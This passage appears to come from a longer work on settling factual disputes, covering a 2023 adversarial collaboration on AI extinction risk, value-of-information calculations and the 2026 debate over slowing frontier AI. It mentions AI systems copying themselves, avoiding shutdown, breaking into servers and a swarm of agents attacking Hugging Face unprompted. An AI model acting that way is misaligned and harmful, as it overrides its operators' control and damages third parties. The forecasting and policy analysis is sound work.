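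### Eight weeks of argument about extinction

Those medians come from an adversarial collaboration that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find what divides them and what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the full account, and a journal version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

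The organisers recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, and the other two were domain experts. All 11 sceptics had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The organisers chose people because they disagreed, so the medians don't show what experts in general believe.

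For eight weeks the participants read, wrote forecasts and argued on an online forum. Every two weeks each sceptic also had a video call with a concerned participant, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept the human population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

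| Median estimate | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Even this small change in estimates wasn't all due to the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to how the public and policymakers had begun to respond to AI risk. GPT-4 had come out just before the project began.

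The extreme definition of catastrophe doesn't explain the gap either. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 32% and 1%.

Rosenberg and colleagues also doubt that misunderstanding explains the disagreement, because each group could summarise most of the other's best arguments in a final survey. But a reader who commented on the Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics had left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that survival requires many things to go right. The omission seems serious because that argument concerns which outcome needs explaining.

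### What a crux is worth

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. They selected the most promising and asked everyone for the probability that each event would happen and the probability of an existential catastrophe if it did. The organisers used these answers to work out the probability of catastrophe if the event didn't happen.

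They then calculated each question's value of information (VOI), the amount that someone should expect to learn from its answer. If C is the crux and U is the catastrophe,

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U))

D measures how far a new probability q is from the old probability p:

D(q, p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

using logarithms to base 10. Statisticians call D the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

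Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show an ability to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7%. The calculation runs as follows:

1. For the rise, D(0.28, 0.20) is about 0.0080.
2. For the fall, D(0.157, 0.20) is about 0.0027.
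3. Weighting these by 35% and 65% gives a VOI of about 0.0045.

If Alice could learn for certain whether the catastrophe will happen, the same formula would give 0.217. Her crux is therefore worth about 2% of perfect knowledge, which is small but similar to the best questions that the concerned group found.

The next table gives each group's median answers for five of the questions.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
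|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators find dangerous autonomous abilities | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Major powers fight a declared war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| The US government requires testing before deployment | 80% | 21% | 10% | 0.1% |

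The groups disagreed most about whether the US government would require testing. But the question had no value of information for the median member of either group, because the answer wouldn't change their estimate of the risk. A mediator who looked only for the widest disagreement would have focused on this question anyway.

Each group's most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group would learn a lot if respected alignment researchers became less worried, but the median sceptic would learn nothing from this. Participants probably chose these questions because they expected people whose reasoning they trusted to change their minds only for a good reason, not because they would follow the crowd.

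The question that did most to bring the groups together was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar evaluator will conclude that leading models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside a controlled setting. For example, Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points (both names are aliases). If the evaluators find these abilities, Yael's estimate will rise to 30.5% while Blake's will hardly change, widening the gap to about 30 points. If they don't, Yael's estimate will fall to 19.4% and the gap will shrink to about 19 points.

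Combining their forecasts gives a 22% chance that the evaluators will find the abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer should remove 5.35% of the pair's disagreement, on a logarithmic measure. The expected gap falls from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.7, a drop of a little less than 5%. Most of that drop comes from the case in which the evaluators don't find the abilities and Yael becomes less worried.

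### A thousand years and two ideas of what is normal

The groups agreed more when the organisers asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms. These included AI halving the human population and making life so bad that the typical person rates it below four out of ten.

| When one of these outcomes first occurs | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
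| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up to 100%.)

The last row implies that the concerned group put the chance of disaster at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%. Their disagreement depends on which harms are counted as well as on timing. The concerned group's final estimate for 2100 was more than 150 times the sceptics' for existential catastrophe but less than five times theirs for the wider list of harms, although the gap in percentage points was larger for the wider list.

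Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, but they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant expected this in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Sceptics expected a long tail of tasks to still need people, robotics to progress slowly, and societies to react to danger.

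The two groups' forecasts rested on different ideas about which claims need defending. The sceptics started from the fact that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years and that the world usually changes slowly, so they thought many things would have to go wrong to cause extinction. The concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, and thought humanity would survive alongside a more intelligent species only if many things went right. They also trusted theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future.

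The two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about how much weight different kinds of evidence deserve. One more observation couldn't settle this, as it might an ordinary factual disagreement. Nor was it a difference in values, since neither group was indifferent to extinction. One reader of the summary suggested that the concerned group relied on theory because it was predicting a break with the past, where precedent can't help. Another replied that long arguments about the future usually turn out to be wrong, whoever makes them. Both points seem right, which may be why eight weeks of discussion changed so few minds.

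### How the forecasts look in late 2026

Most of the questions stay open until 2030, but some events already bear on them. The break-ins of summer 2026 made the sceptics' 1% estimate on the evaluator question look low, though they don't settle it by themselves. The question requires an evaluator to find that a model can copy itself, gather the resources to keep running and resist a shutdown. A model that gets into a server hasn't necessarily done any of these.

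Some concerned participants said in 2023 that a positive finding would reassure rather than alarm them, because it would show that evaluators could catch dangerous abilities in time.

Another question is whether a developer will disable or destroy an expensive system after it seeks power, which could include hacking on its own initiative. The concerned group's median forecast was 30% and the sceptics' was 5%. OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but withholding a release isn't obviously the same as disabling a model. People who agree about what OpenAI did could therefore still disagree about how to score the forecast.

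Other events would have reassured at least one group. The organisers asked about an enforced international pause of at least six months, and Anthropic's six-week delay falls well short of that. They also asked whether investment in AI would fall to a quarter of its 2021 level, which looks unlikely after Anthropic's stock market debut.

The earlier tournament offers a clearer test. Superforecasters expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, about ten years before the superforecasters' date and five before the experts'. This supports the experts on the pace of progress, but it isn't evidence that AI will kill people. When the Institute later compared the tournament forecasters' accuracy on resolved questions with their views on long-term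 risk, it found no clear link.

### Tests, dates and trees

Factual disputes need a procedure that can show someone to be wrong, and the most direct is an agreed test. OpenAI's head of product and the hospital's security head disagreed about whether use or testing is the better way to find faults. They could have one team test the model for 12 weeks while a few volunteers use it on isolated machines, and then count the serious faults that each group found first. Before the trial, they should agree on what counts as a serious fault, who will count the faults, and what each of them will conclude from each possible result. Otherwise, the loser can claim afterwards that the test was unfair.

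Where no experiment is possible, the parties can make forecasts with dates. Suppose one gives an 80% chance that a rival will release an equally capable model within three months and the other gives 30%. The Brier score, a common penalty for forecasting error, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the rival releases its model in that time, the penalties are 0.04 and 0.49. One result could be luck, but after 50 such questions a regulator would have some idea whose forecasts to trust.

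A conditional tree connects near-term events to a distant one. Forecasters start with a question that will soon have an answer, ask what would follow from each possible answer, and repeat this along each branch. The Institute has a separate project that builds such trees from AI experts' forecasts. A tree can show how people would react if several surprising things happened together, which Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask in the adversarial collaboration.

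In this invented example, two forecasters consider whether evaluators will find dangerous autonomous abilities by 2030 and, if so, whether governments will enforce common limits by 2035.

| | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find the abilities | 10% | 50% |
| Governments then enforce limits | 80% | 20% |
| Risk of catastrophe: abilities and limits | 1% | 1% |
| Risk of catastrophe: abilities, no limits | 10% | 10% |
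| Risk of catastrophe: no such abilities found | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Overall risk | 0.7% | 4.4% |

The first forecaster's overall risk is 0.10 × (0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 10%) + 0.90 × 0.5%, or about 0.7%. The two forecasters agree about the danger at the end of every branch and differ only about evaluators and governments, so they should agree completely by 2035. Among the real participants, the sceptics' median risk would be 1% and the concerned group's 25% even if evaluators found the dangerous abilities. Most of their disagreement was about the danger at the ends of the branches, so it could not be settled early.

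### Can a language model name the cruxes in advance?

All these procedures depend on asking the right question, and 250 attempts in the adversarial collaboration produced only a few good ones. A language model could suggest thousands of questions. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can at least predict which questions their own forecasts will disagree about.

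The study had models forecast 59 college basketball games nine times each, and 15 events on the forecasting site Metaculus about 30 times each. It looked for cruxes in three ways:

- It asked a model, before any forecasting, which factual questions the forecasts would disagree on.
- It took the cruxes from the reasoning in a single forecast.
- It compared forecasts in pairs and recorded the factual questions on which they took different sides.

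To check the predictions, the researchers pooled the cruxes from the first and third methods, grouped those that paraphrased each other, and counted the groups that contained cruxes from both methods. They then shuffled the method labels at random and counted again. The real labels produced fewer such groups than the shuffled ones. Reading one forecast helped, but many cruxes were still missed.

For example, on a question about whether Frontier Airlines would go bankrupt, a model predicted that the crux would be whether the company kept enough cash. That is a sensible question, but it doesn't explain the disagreement if the answer is the same in every forecast. The forecasts may instead differ over how much a rival airline's bankruptcy matters. The models seem to have named important topics without identifying which ones were in dispute.

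For the Metaculus events, the model predicting the cruxes may have lacked relevant evidence, because it was given only the question while the forecasts drew on web searches. Missing evidence can't explain its basketball results, because there it had every scouting report the forecasts used. Reber and colleagues studied disagreement among a model's own forecasts, not between people, so a model might do better or worse at predicting why a developer and a regulator disagree.

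Organisers could try a version of the third method with people, asking each participant to write down a forecast and reasons independently, and then comparing the answers in pairs. More participants will probably reveal more cruxes. In the basketball games, two forecasts typically produced four distinct cruxes and nine produced 28, with no sign of levelling off.

### The science court

Somebody may have to rule on a factual dispute if the parties can't agree on a test. In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an institution to make such rulings, which became known as the science court. He wanted it to separate the scientific part of a public decision from the moral and political parts, separate judges from advocates, and publish the judges' conclusions.

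In 1976, a task force led by Kantrowitz worked out a procedure in which each side would choose an advocate and submit factual statements. Any statement the other side accepted would stand. The advocates would cross-examine each other on the rest before a panel of scientists from neighbouring fields with no stake in the outcome. The panel would say what was known and how certain it was, but wouldn't recommend a policy.

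Critics answered that judges can't keep values out of such findings, for much the same reasons that Rudner and Douglas gave. Allan Mazur, the sociologist discussed earlier, treated this as a practical question. He had opposing experts state their factual claims precisely enough for the other side to accept or reject, and tried the approach on a dispute about the health effects of high-voltage power lines. Writing claims this way doesn't remove every value judgement, but both sides know what to look for when a claim specifies a field strength and a measurable effect, whereas they could argue about what counts as danger if the claim were only that "power lines are dangerous".

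A dispute over a real power line showed the limits of the idea. In the late 1970s, Minnesota's governor proposed a science court for a line that farmers opposed. The farmers wanted the hearing to cover more than health, because they also questioned whether the line was needed and why it had to cross their land. The court never met, but a ruling that the line was harmless would have answered the utility's question without addressing most of the farmers' objections.

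A science court on frontier AI could usefully ask whether wide access to a model like GPT-6 Cyber helps defenders more than attackers. Saxe and OpenAI's critics could each name an advocate. It would be harder to find judges who understand the subject and have no ties to a developer, and the court would need access to the developer's private test logs. If the developer could choose which logs to hand over, cross-examination wouldn't make up for the ones it withheld.

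### When the outcome lies decades away

None of these procedures helps much with a question about 2100. A court can rule only on existing evidence, and nobody can score the forecasts in time to use them. Most research on human forecasting covers events less than two years ahead. One study cited by Rosenberg and colleagues found that experts' 25-year forecasts were better than simple extrapolation on some questions, but much less accurate than their short-term forecasts.

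Disputes about the probability of a rare event are hard to settle by observation, even when the event could happen soon. Suppose the developer thinks each release carries a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and the regulator thinks 2%. One safe release only slightly favours the developer, who expected it with 99.9% probability, over the regulator, who expected it with 98%. If every release carried the same independent risk, it would take about 156 safe releases in a row to make the evidence 20 to 1 in the developer's favour. If the regulator is right, there is about a 96% chance of a catastrophe within those 156 releases.

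Someone who thinks the risk is low should also think that new evidence is unlikely to convince her it is high. If she is consistent, her estimate today must equal the probability-weighted average of the estimates she might hold later. So if she puts the risk at 0.1%, she can't believe there is more than a 10% chance that she will raise it to 1% or above. She can be open to evidence and still expect her estimate to be about the same in 2030.

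People may not know how events would change their views. The organisers asked the concerned group twice about the same scenario, in which AI caused two disasters of increasing size by 2030. After about ten minutes' thought, the group's median estimate of existential risk if this happened was 37%. After about an hour, it was 17%, with individual answers ranging from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants also predicted that new policies would change their estimates little, but several then lowered their estimates because policymakers had started to pay attention.

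### When more evidence doesn't help

Everything so far assumes that the parties want to know the answer. Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, argued in *How Science Makes Environmental Controversies Worse* (2004) that many apparently factual disputes are really about values. Because nature is complicated, different disciplines can supply sound facts to opposing sides, and further research gives each side more evidence to cite. He pointed to the proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where years of study made scientists less certain about how water moved through the rock. He advised arguing openly about values and settling on goals before asking scientists how to reach them.

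The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues found something similar in individuals. In the experiment reported in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, about 1,100 Americans read a small table of results that was easy to misinterpret. Some saw results for a skin cream, and others saw the same numbers presented as results for a ban on carrying concealed handguns. People who were good with numbers usually read the skin-cream table correctly. With the handgun table, they did much better when the correct answer suited their politics, so the most numerate people were the most divided. Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results, but the finding is a reason not to assume that better education or clearer charts will end a dispute.

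Sarewitz's warning fits some arguments about frontier AI better than others. It doesn't explain the gap between 0.12% and 20% very well, because several sceptics considered even a 1% risk of extinction far too high to accept. One said that a 1% and a 25% chance of most people dying call for the same policy response. Participants in the collaboration had no release to approve or shares to sell, but one reader who commented on the Institute's summary suspected a less obvious interest, since AI safety researchers would be among the most important people in history if they were right.

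Developers and regulators have interests in the outcome, so their factual arguments may disguise a value conflict. One sign of this is that the arguments keep changing while the conclusion stays the same. A developer might oppose a delay because rivals will release anyway. When a rival agrees to wait, the developer says that testing finds few faults, and when testing finds many, it says that the faults are harmless. Each claim is worth checking, but here three checks have left the developer's position unchanged. The developer may sincerely hold all three reasons, though, so it would be fairer to ask at the start for all of them and for the combination of results that would make it accept a delay. If it can't name one, more research on the faults is unlikely to change its position.

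## What does the 2026 dispute over slowing frontier AI look like when it is set out?

Hardly anyone who argued about slowing frontier AI in 2026 said what evidence would change their mind, but the main parties gave their reasons in a letter, two essays, a company statement, social media posts and remarks to reporters. Sorting those reasons into the five kinds of premise helps show which of their differences evidence could settle.

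### From a letter to a proposed law

In late July, employees of several frontier developers published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, gives its full text and counts 1,224 signatures. The signatories wrote that AI companies think they may soon automate AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing the whole frontier of AI development, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

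On 12 September Amodei went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside every frontier company with the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and governments would seek a global agreement. According to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*, Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier."

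President Trump rejected the idea the next day. AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* quotes him saying that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen". A day later he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, as AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a ‘SICK conspiracy’* (2026) reports. Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, disagreed with Amodei for different reasons. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) describes his view that each company has the incentive to slow down when safety requires it and needn't wait for an industry-wide agreement.

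On 30 November Amodei and OpenAI both published new proposals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and pacing of the frontier in general. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. They also want developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each in a series of capability thresholds.

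Amodei's speed limit is a waiting period. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier in research on later models, except for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. The wait gives people time to study a model before it helps to build the next one. Even if building a model took no time, a 14-day wait would limit a chain of models, each helping to build the next, to 26 a year, and a 90-day wait would limit it to four.

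### What each party has said

The table lists premises that the parties stated in these texts or to reporters. A dash marks a gap, and "inferred" marks a premise that a party didn't state but that its argument seems to need.

| | Definition | Current fact | Forecast | Causal claim | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the letter | — | The world lacks the tools to pace the frontier. | AI progress may outrun people's ability to control it. | Competition discourages any company or country from slowing alone. | Having the option to slow is worth the cost of preparing it. (Inferred) |
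| Amodei | Pacing means taking time for safeguards, not halting training. | AI already speeds up AI research. | Within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents could be able to take over the internet. | Coordinated pacing would reduce the risk without costing the US its lead. | Authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. |
| Altman and OpenAI | Perplexity is the closest approximation to a model's IQ. | OpenAI doesn't know whether its rivals apply comparable standards. | AI far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. | Shared standards keep cautious companies from falling behind. | Human control matters more than having superintelligence. |
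| Zuckerberg | Trust and alignment are capabilities. | Meta delayed its Muse model without asking rivals to wait. | Trust and alignment will set the best models apart. | Liability and customers push each company towards safety. | The power of AI should be spread widely. |
| Trump | — | The US leads China. | The dangers that critics describe won't happen. | Limits on AI would help China. | The US should stay ahead. |
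| American public, in polls | — | — | — | — | AI is moving too fast, or should slow down. |

Filling in the table required some judgement. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" has no entry because it could be a forecast about national power or a statement of what matters to him. The polls are also ambiguous, because "too fast" combines a belief about speed with a view about what speed would be right.

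Only Amodei explains what he means by slowing, and the parties often answer different questions. The signatories of the July letter want a future slowdown to be possible. Amodei wants one now, but calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. Zuckerberg objects to an industry-wide agreement but approves of a company slowing down by itself. Reporters asked Trump two questions at once, whether the industry should slow down and whether it should be more regulated. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the July letter. He and Zuckerberg don't necessarily disagree, since someone can want governments to have the tools for a slowdown and still think nobody needs to use them.

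### How fast is AI speeding up AI research?

The main forecast in dispute concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. Amodei believes it has drastically sped up progress since about the summer of 2026. The signatories wrote only that its effect is hard to predict. When OpenAI endorsed their letter, it said only that AI might "at some point in the future" accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by early September OpenAI's chief scientist was saying that no company had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed.

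Anthropic's best-known evidence is that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its systems. This shows that AI does much of the work, but not how much faster the work goes. Programmers might spend the time they save checking the code, or the company might be short of computing power rather than code. A better measure would be how many months of ordinary progress a company makes in one month with AI's help. If the companies agreed on how to calculate this and let outside evaluators do it, the parties could make dated forecasts and later check whose were right.

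Amodei's 6 to 12 months end between March and September 2027. An uneventful year wouldn't show that he was wrong, because he worries that a swarm *could* take over the internet. To test his claim, evaluators would have to run a swarm on an isolated copy of a large network, and the parties would need to agree beforehand on how large the network must be.

Companies that agree about the speed of AI progress can still act differently. Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, and Freedom Bunker notes that Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic saw similar signs and delayed its next model. Kilpatrick's remark doesn't explain Google's pace. Google may believe its safeguards are good enough, or it may disagree with Anthropic about what a delay would achieve.

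### Would a slowdown hand the lead to rivals?

Trump and Amodei make opposite causal claims about China. Trump says that limits on AI would help it, while Amodei says that companies could pace themselves without sacrificing America's lead. The effect on that lead depends heavily on how China responds. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers carried on at full speed, Anthropic's six-week delay would use up between 12% and 23% of a lead of that size.

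A longer slowdown is harder to reconcile with keeping the American lead. In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. That is at least as long as the lead, so for the US to stay ahead, China would have to slow down too or be held back.

Amodei doubts that a deal with China could be enforced. Business Day's *Trump criticises ‘very negative forces’ raising AI concerns* (2026) reports his view that checks on cheating would have to be "ironclad", and that he doesn't know whether this is possible. His case for a long slowdown therefore relies heavily on export controls, which restrict China's access to advanced computer chips. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, instead wants international coordination, because he thinks a race with China could be as dangerous as a race between companies.

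thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that the lead is safer than Amodei suggests, because China might not push the frontier much further after catching up. If Chinese progress depends partly on following American models, an American slowdown would slow both countries. Researchers could look for this in the record of past releases, by checking whether Chinese models improved less after quiet periods in the US. The pauses of 2026 have been too short to reveal much.

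A similar dispute is about whether a company can slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports growing agreement in July that no company could risk it. Since then, OpenAI has paused training of its most capable models and Anthropic has delayed its next model. Zuckerberg says Meta held back Muse for several months without asking anyone else to do the same. So companies can slow down alone, at least for weeks or months. But OpenAI reports "a real competitive cost", and none of these delays was anywhere near as long as the year or two that Amodei thinks useful.

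Zuckerberg's argument also depends on liability, the rule that companies pay for harm they cause. Liability works less well for very large harms because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $1 billion, so it has no financial reason to spend more than $1 billion on prevention. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation. Zuckerberg could answer that customers would leave an unsafe company long before a disaster, which may be true of faults customers can see.

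### How much risk, and who decides?

None of the parties states how much risk it would accept. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small" and that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. He gives no number, and thezvi complains that he doesn't explain why he believes this or how he would notice if it became false.

Soares, who thinks the letter is too mild, comes closer to giving a limit. He says experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% or a 90% chance of destroying civilisation, and that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, someone would close it immediately. He would apparently close it at 2%, so the experts' disagreement doesn't change his verdict. But the comparison leaves out rivals. Amodei fears that stopping American AI would lead another country to develop more dangerous AI, and closing a bridge carries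 no similar risk. Soares and Amodei may both think a 2% risk of extinction is intolerable but disagree about how to reduce it.

Several parties mention the benefits that a delay would postpone, but don't say how much risk those benefits justify. OpenAI calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI. One of its employees signed the letter but promised to fight against a permanent pause, for the sake of eliminating death and disease. Trump expects AI to be "more good than bad, but by a lot". That could be true even if AI carried a small chance of catastrophe, so it doesn't tell us whether he would accept that chance.

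The parties differ more openly about who should decide:

- Amodei wants Congress to set rules and an agency to enforce at least some of them.
- OpenAI thinks that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but doesn't say how. Landemore's global assembly would be one way.
- Zuckerberg leaves the pace to each company, with advice from a wide range of outside evaluators.
- Trump offers himself.

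Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. Le Pogam could accept every forecast about AI and still object, because his objection is about how much to trust regulators. That question is partly causal, since evidence from other industries could show how often regulators misuse such powers.

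The US government had already used such powers before Trump dismissed guardrails. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers after officials judged the model similarly capable. So Trump's administration accepts that the state may hold back a model, and his disagreement with Amodei is partly about whether Congress should specify in law when it may do so.

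### Would agreement on the forecasts end the dispute?

The swap test helps here, although the answers have to be inferences because nobody put the questions to the parties.

If Amodei came to believe, as Trump does, that the dangers won't happen, he would lose his main reason to slow down. He says that slowing made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to do much harm. Trump might not change his position even if he expected a swarm to be able to take over the internet within a year, because he could still think that limits would help China and that winning matters more. He might also reply that his own supervision is enough. House Speaker Mike Johnson shares Trump's concern about losing the lead but wants some guardrails so that AI "doesn't run away", which suggests that the forecast matters to some people who accept Trump's premise about China.

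A shared forecast would probably do less to bring Amodei and Zuckerberg together. Zuckerberg doesn't deny that AI could improve itself, and urges companies to put most of their computing power into products instead of racing towards self-improvement. His case rests on incentives, so good evidence that companies cut corners on safety whenever a rival gets close would give him a reason to accept common rules. He might still resist rules that concentrated power in a few companies or institutions, since he also says that AI's power should be widely distributed.

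Zuckerberg and Trump both oppose an industry-wide slowdown, but their stated reasons mostly differ. If China agreed to a slowdown that inspectors could verify, that would largely remove Trump's stated objection but not Zuckerberg's.

Amodei and Altman were allies in September, but their November proposals put limits on different things. Amodei would limit how fast models can help to build their successors, to give safety work time to catch up. OpenAI would limit how intelligent models become relative to people, even if developers aligned them perfectly, because people might still be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. If researchers solved alignment in 2030 and everyone agreed that they had, Amodei's stated reasons for going slowly would be much weaker, but OpenAI's first principle would still apply. Better forecasts could therefore reveal a disagreement that neither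 has had to address.

They may also disagree about measurement. OpenAI thinks that perplexity, used with other tests, is the most promising basis for thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. If it gave one piece a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely pieces each time. A lower number means better prediction. The result depends on the text chosen and on how a model divides it into pieces, so companies would need a common test. Even then, two models with the same perplexity might differ greatly in how often they break out of a test environment.

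The letter's signatories are in the opposite position from Amodei and Trump, because agreeing on the forecasts might start a dispute among them. Dean Ball of OpenAI said he didn't know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, only that there should be a plan. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might urgently want a slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another colleague opposes stopping altogether. All three could sign because the letter asked only for preparation, and thezvi says some of its wording is deliberately ambiguous. If AI research accelerated as quickly as Carroll fears, they would have to decide what to do with the tools they had asked for.

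Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting a pause: authoritarian states might get ahead, AI has great benefits, and AI can be built safely. Thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party, which would remove the first reason. His answer could help to separate the facts from the values in his position. If he said yes, his dispute with people who want a pause would be mainly about whether such a pause could work. If he said no, the dispute would be about the other two reasons, and a treaty with China wouldn't settle it.

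### Values already written into rules

Companies and governments are already making decisions under rules that reflect answers to the disputed questions. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. It dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and no longer commits to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. This condition combines a causal claim, that one company's pause does little good while others continue, with a judgement that the remaining risk is worth taking. People who accept the causal claim could still reject the judgement.

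Nine months later Anthropic delayed its next model without waiting for its rivals. It says it will delay further if it isn't satisfied by January, but it hasn't said publicly what would satisfy it. OpenAI's second principle has a similar gap, since it requires "sufficient" safeguards. At the first threshold, OpenAI wants to focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can keep track of what a model is doing. Even if evaluators could follow a model's reasoning in 99.5% of its runs, somebody would still have to decide whether that was enough.

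Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must define in advance, and justify, the criteria by which they will judge whether a large-scale risk is acceptable. Setting the criteria in advance should make it harder to move a threshold after seeing the test results. Developers must also allow a safety margin and not go ahead with a model whose risks they judge unacceptable. But each developer proposes its own criteria, so two companies can sign the code and accept different levels of risk.

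In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi and colleagues describe aviation's limit of one failure in a billion flight-hours, a single public number that applies to every manufacturer. Frontier developers, by contrast, mostly set their own limits, often by reference to capabilities or to marginal risk. Because they measure marginal risk from different baselines, two companies that tolerate the same added risk can reach opposite decisions about the same model.

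Aviation regulators can check their limit against millions of flights, but nobody has comparable records for catastrophes caused by AI. The lack of records is a good reason to be wary of a number such as one in a million per model. It doesn't explain why the developer should choose the threshold when much of the harm would fall on other people.

The White House accord also leaves open how much risk is acceptable. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January 2027. An auditor can check whether a company meets its own standards, but a company that sets them too low can pass the audit and still expose outsiders to a risk that most of them would reject.

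Amodei specifies a length for his waiting period, and choosing it involves both a factual question about how long people need to examine a new model and a value judgement about how many weeks of medical research to give up for a better examination. Anthropic's voluntary wait is less than a quarter of the minimum that Amodei wants Congress to impose. Competition may explain the difference, because a voluntary wait delays only Anthropic, while a law would also delay its rivals.

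### Motives and missing people

A table of stated premises can't show why people stated them. Le Pogam suspects that if frontier developers are regulated, the established companies, with their many lawyers, would write the rules and keep others out. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of this. His proposals would look the same whether he made them out of fear of AI or fear of competitors. Anthropic's delay costs it money, which is some evidence that he is sincere, but since Anthropic has already chosen to wait, it would also gain from a law that made its rivals wait.

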